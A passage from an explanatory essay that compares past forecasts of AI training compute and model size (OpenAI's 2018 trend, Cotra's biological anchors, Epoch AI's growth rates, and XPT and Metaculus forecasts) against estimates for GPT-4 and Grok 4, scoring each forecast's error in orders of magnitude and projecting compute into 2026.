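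OpenAI's account of the years before 2018 helps explain why. Researchers mostly used one to eight processors until 2014 and 10 to 100 until 2016, then found ways to use many more at once. That growth was catching up, much like OpenAI's later jump to 10,000 processors for GPT-3, which made Huang's trend so steep.

### Early warnings about cost

OpenAI did consider cost. It thought the hardware for the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars, compared with a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year, and concluded that absolute limits were far away. At its own growth rate they were not. If a run used $5 million of hardware and chips did not get cheaper, the hardware for a single run would have cost the entire trillion in about five years:

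log₂($1 trillion / $5 million) ≈ 17.6 doublings

17.6 × 3.4 months ≈ 60 months

Halving the price of computation every two and a half years would have postponed that by only about eight months.

Within weeks, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018) warned that experiments growing this fast would become unaffordable. The essay *On AI and Compute* summarises a further argument by Ben Garfinkel. If huge increases in compute had produced only the progress seen so far, he argued, people should expect less from adding more, and progress could not continue at that pace either.

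In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote that the growth rate "cannot be sustained for long" and that a slowdown might already have begun. They calculated that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times the compute of the 2012 model. OpenAI had reported a 300,000-fold increase up to 2017, so compute had doubled only once in about two and a half years. Their reasons for expecting a slowdown included the cost of training and the limited supply of AI chips.

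These writers were right about the 3.4-month doubling, but a reader who concluded from them that growth was nearly over would have been wrong. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, compute increased 67-fold in 34 months, doubling every 5.6 months. A later paper, CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, still said that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Compute was growing more slowly than in the 2010s, but the largest known run of 2025 used about 24 times as much as GPT-4.

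### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, which the blog Cold Takes describes as powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the numbers Cotra used.

Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. She took her reference points, or anchors, from biology: the computation done over the whole of evolution, the computation a person's brain does in a lifetime, the brain's computing power, and the information in the human genome. All of them depended on how many operations per second a brain performs, which Carlsmith had studied. His middle figure of 10¹⁵ corresponds to a dense model with about 50 trillion parameters, if the model processes ten tokens a second at two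 operations per parameter. Cotra was therefore considering models of roughly the same size as Huang and Cerebras were, but the date she forecast depended on spending and chips.

She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. To project the growth after that, she worked backwards from what a company could spend in 2040. Large technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, had market values near $1 trillion and could borrow against them. She thought one of them might by 2040 spend hundreds of billions on a project to build transformative AI, including about $100 billion on computation for the final run. Getting from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes a doubling about every two years. After 2040, spending would grow more slowly until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.

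Her 2020 figures also included a price: in 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Multiplying the two gives a forecast of compute for that year:

$1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A five-year forecast was therefore right to within 0.1 orders of magnitude.

Luck played a part in the accuracy of Cotra's 2020 forecast, because she had probably overestimated spending and underestimated what money could buy, and the two errors cancelled out. In 2022 she raised her estimate of what a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nvidia's newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a half or a third of the rental price she had assumed, and developers were using about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of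 a third. At the new price, $1 billion would have bought 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which was 0.9 orders of magnitude too high. She also thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become a little less likely, because technology shares had fallen.

The later part of Cotra's path looks too slow so far. If spending doubles every two years and the price of computation halves every two and a half, the compute of the largest run less than doubles each year, whereas it had been growing by a factor of four or five. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a similar criticism by a reviewer named Crox, who compared her inputs with data from 2020 to 2025 and found that she had underestimated the annual growth of "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms as extra computation.

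### Epoch AI's growth rates

Early in 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who had compiled the long record of model sizes, published a similar record of training compute. According to Epoch AI's later summary, the compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022, doubling every six months. Sevilla's team put the very large models that companies had been building since about 2015 in a separate group, whose compute doubled only about every ten months.

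They looked into why OpenAI had found such a fast growth rate. Much depended on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, two versions of the same program that used far more compute than anything else of their time. When they removed both from the set of record-setting models, the trend line fitted the rest much better, and the upper end of the estimated growth rate changed greatly.

Sevilla and colleagues did not forecast GPT-4, but their two rates give very different figures for it when applied to GPT-3's compute over 34 months:

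3.14 × 10²³ × 2^(34/6) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

3.14 × 10²³ × 2^(34/10) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Projecting from GPT-3, a six-month doubling time gives a figure for GPT-4 only 0.1 orders of magnitude below its estimated training compute, while a ten-month doubling time gives one 0.8 orders of magnitude below. For Grok 4, released 62 months after GPT-3, the six-month rate gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, again 0.1 orders of magnitude too low. The ten-month rate gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimate.

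In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with many more models and found growth of four to five times a year. The rate was similar for notable models overall, the largest models, the leading language models and the top models of the leading companies. This time Epoch AI explicitly recommended the figure as a starting point for forecasts, to be adjusted for possible bottlenecks or accelerations. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at this rate gives between 5.3 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, at most 0.3 orders of magnitude above the estimate for Grok 4.

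The estimated growth rate of training compute has barely changed in later versions. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put it at 4.4 times a year since 2010. By July 2026, Epoch AI put growth for the leading language models since 2020 at about five times a year, with a range of four to six.

### Forecasts by judgement

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and 89 experts on global risks. Just over 30 of the superforecasters predicted how much would be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Their median for 2024 was $35 million, with a range of $10 million to $70 million.

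The superforecasters' median proved too low within months. When Hadshar compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates in July 2023, the most expensive known run had already cost more than $35 million, though less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If such a run cost $35 million to $100 million in March 2023 and costs then followed this trend, the cost reached $160 million to $460 million by the end of 2024. On that rough estimate, the median was 0.7 to 1.1 orders of magnitude too low.

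They were even more cautious in their longer-term forecasts. They expected spending to double only every 8.4 years from 2024 to 2050, which would bring the largest run to about $300 million in 2050. If spending had followed Cottier and colleagues' trend, developers would have reached that level by 2025.

In their written arguments, many forecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some teams wrote that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that large companies were cutting costs, and that status might have driven recent spending. Another argument was that a shortage of text would lead to smaller models and less compute. Expecting smaller models was reasonable in 2022, after the Chinchilla study. But Chinchilla had used as much compute as the much larger Gopher, so smaller models gave no reason to expect cheaper training.

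Experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters. After discussion, the superforecasters raised theirs slightly and the experts lowered theirs, which made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

The XPT forecasts look better when converted into compute. The superforecasters' median forecast was that a dollar would buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024, based on retail chip prices. Combined with their median for spending on the largest training run, this implies a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about half of an outside estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, which is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The conversion is rough because large developers did not pay retail prices. Both medians were too low, and GPT-4 had nearly reached the implied figure 21 months before the deadline.

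In a Metaculus tournament whose results came out in February 2023, professional forecasters reportedly gave a median of 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run by 2025, and public forecasters gave 6.6 × 10²⁵. Both were about an order of magnitude below the compute used to train Grok 4. The professionals' figures for 2023 and 2025 imply a doubling about every 11 months, close to the slower of Sevilla and colleagues' two rates. The Metaculus question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* covered several dates. For one of them, the median forecast was 17,000 petaflop-days and the result was 321,000 (about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP), 19 times the forecast.

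The Forecasting Research Institute's retrospective, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, examines the 38 XPT questions that had been resolved but does not discuss the one on compute spending. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, while subject experts had given 24.6 percent. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. The compute forecasts fit that finding, since Epoch AI's data already showed a fourfold annual increase when the tournament opened.

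### The forecasts side by side

The table gives each forecast's error in orders of magnitude. It compares forecasts for March 2023 with GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, forecasts for 2025 with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Huang's forecast with GPT-4's leaked parameter count of 1.8 trillion.

| Forecast or trend | Published | Date tested | Figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero | 2018 | March 2023 | 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.6 too high |
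| Sevilla and colleagues, six-month doubling from GPT-3 | 2022 | March 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.1 too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ten-month doubling from GPT-3 | 2022 | March 2023 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.8 too low |
| Huang, model size | 2021 | March 2023 | 100 trillion parameters | 1.7 too high |
| Cotra, spending × price | 2020 | 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.1 too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, six-month doubling from GPT-3 | 2022 | July 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.1 too low |
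| Sevilla and colleagues, ten-month doubling from GPT-3 | 2022 | July 2025 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 too low |
| Metaculus professionals | 2023 | 2025 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 too low |
| Metaculus public | 2023 | 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.9 too low |
| Epoch AI, four to five times a year from GPT-4 | 2024 | July 2025 | 5.3 to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.0 to 0.3 too high |

Huang's deadline was the end of 2023 rather than March, but GPT-4 was probably still the largest language model in general use then, so his error would be the same.

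All but one of the compute forecasts were more accurate than Huang's. The exception was OpenAI's trend, which, like the growth rate Huang quoted, was too fast to last. If models had kept growing at Huang's rate after GPT-3, doubling in size every two and a half months, the largest would have had about 2,200 trillion parameters in March 2023, 3.1 orders of magnitude more than the leaked figure. Huang's forecast was closer because it was lower than that rate implied.

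### Why compute can be steadier than size

A training run's compute is the number of processors multiplied by the speed each one achieves and the length of the run. Companies can change these only within limits, since they set budgets in advance, chip factories take years to expand and a run cannot go on indefinitely. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending and some to better hardware. For the ten largest models at any time, it attributes about 40 percent of the growth to additional processors, or 48 percent for the top five.

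Forecasters can also predict some of the limits on compute growth. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year and could last a full year by about 2029, though the range runs from 2026 to 2036. Runs longer than a year are unlikely, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and the other factors kept growing as before, annual growth in training compute would fall from about five times to 3.6 times. Nobody could have made a comparable calculation for parameter counts in 2021, because the hardware didn't determine how developers would divide their compute between model size and training data.

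Depending on that division, GPT-4's estimated compute could have trained a dense model with 12 trillion parameters or one with 0.4 trillion. Switching to mixture-of-experts models changed parameter counts again. Compute grew at about the same rate throughout, doubling every 5.6 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Most of the successful compute forecasts had an easier task because they covered shorter periods. Epoch AI published its 2024 rate about 14 months before Grok 4 came out, and Sevilla and colleagues published theirs 13 months before GPT-4. Huang looked up to 32 months ahead, and OpenAI's trend had to hold for almost five years after publication. Cotra's forecast is the only one in the table that did well over a comparable period, partly because its errors offset each other.

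Epoch AI also had more data. When it found that training compute was doubling every six months, its record covered 12 years, while the models on Huang's chart spanned only 27 months. But a longer record did not ensure an accurate forecast. At a growth rate estimated from 129 models, parameter counts would have reached Huang's figure of 100 trillion in mid-2023.

The choice of starting point matters at least as much. The next table shows the error for March 2023 with each of the three compute growth rates and three possible starting models. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train by the usual formula.

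| Starting model | Doubling every 3.4 months | Every 6 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 3.6 too high | 1.1 too high | 0.2 too low |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 1.2 too high | 0.1 too low | 0.8 too low |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | 0.1 too high | 0.5 too low | 0.9 too low |

Each of the three rates comes within 0.2 orders of magnitude of GPT-4 from some starting model, so a good result for 2023 alone proves little. For July 2025, only the six-month doubling from GPT-3 remains accurate, at 0.1 orders of magnitude too low. The ten-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero is 0.7 too low, and the 3.4-month doubling from Megatron-Turing NLG is 1.2 too high. This second test is the best evidence that the six-month rate described a real trend.

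Even so, a reader in early 2022 could easily have picked the wrong rate. GPT-4 was bound to be one of the very large models, and Sevilla and colleagues estimated that training compute for those doubled every ten months. A reader would have chosen the six-month doubling time only if they expected compute for the largest models to start growing as fast as it did for notable models in general.

Forecasts of model size would also have been more accurate with slower growth rates. If model sizes had doubled every eight months after GPT-3, as they did among models below the parameter gap, the largest would have had 3.3 trillion parameters in March 2023, 0.3 orders of magnitude above the leaked total for GPT-4. The 14-month doubling time between GPT-3 and PaLM gives 0.9 trillion, which is 0.3 orders of magnitude too low. Huang's forecast therefore did worse than the best compute trend partly because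 he chose a bad growth rate.

An error of one order of magnitude also means something different for size than for compute. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters would have needed between 1.8 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, depending on how much text it was trained on. As a forecast of compute, Huang's prediction was therefore too high by 0.9 to 4.8 orders of magnitude. That range runs from much better than OpenAI's trend to much worse.

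The forecasts are scored against estimates. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, and the figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, which also produced the most successful growth rates. If the estimate for GPT-4 is wrong by a factor of three, the margin OpenAI allowed for its own calculations in 2018, the six-month doubling forecast could be anywhere from 0.6 orders of magnitude too low to 0.4 too high. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between forecasts are therefore not meaningful. OpenAI's trend would still be more than three orders of magnitude too high. Huang's score depends on an unconfirmed leak of GPT-4's parameter count, but the model would have needed about 28 times the leaked number to bring his error down to 0.3.

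### Training compute in 2026

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run by then would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth may have slowed, or there may be larger runs that are not public, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the compute of their leading models.

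The models with published sizes almost certainly used less training compute than Grok 4. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would have had to process about 800 trillion tokens to match it in pre-training, more than twice the central estimate for all usable public text. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 Nvidia processors for 38 days. If each processor sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, a fairly generous assumption, the run used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 processors for two months, which on the same assumption comes to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as GPT-4.

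If training compute doubles every six months from GPT-3's level, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's growth rate of four to five times a year, starting from Grok 4, gives 3.6 × 10²⁷ to 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
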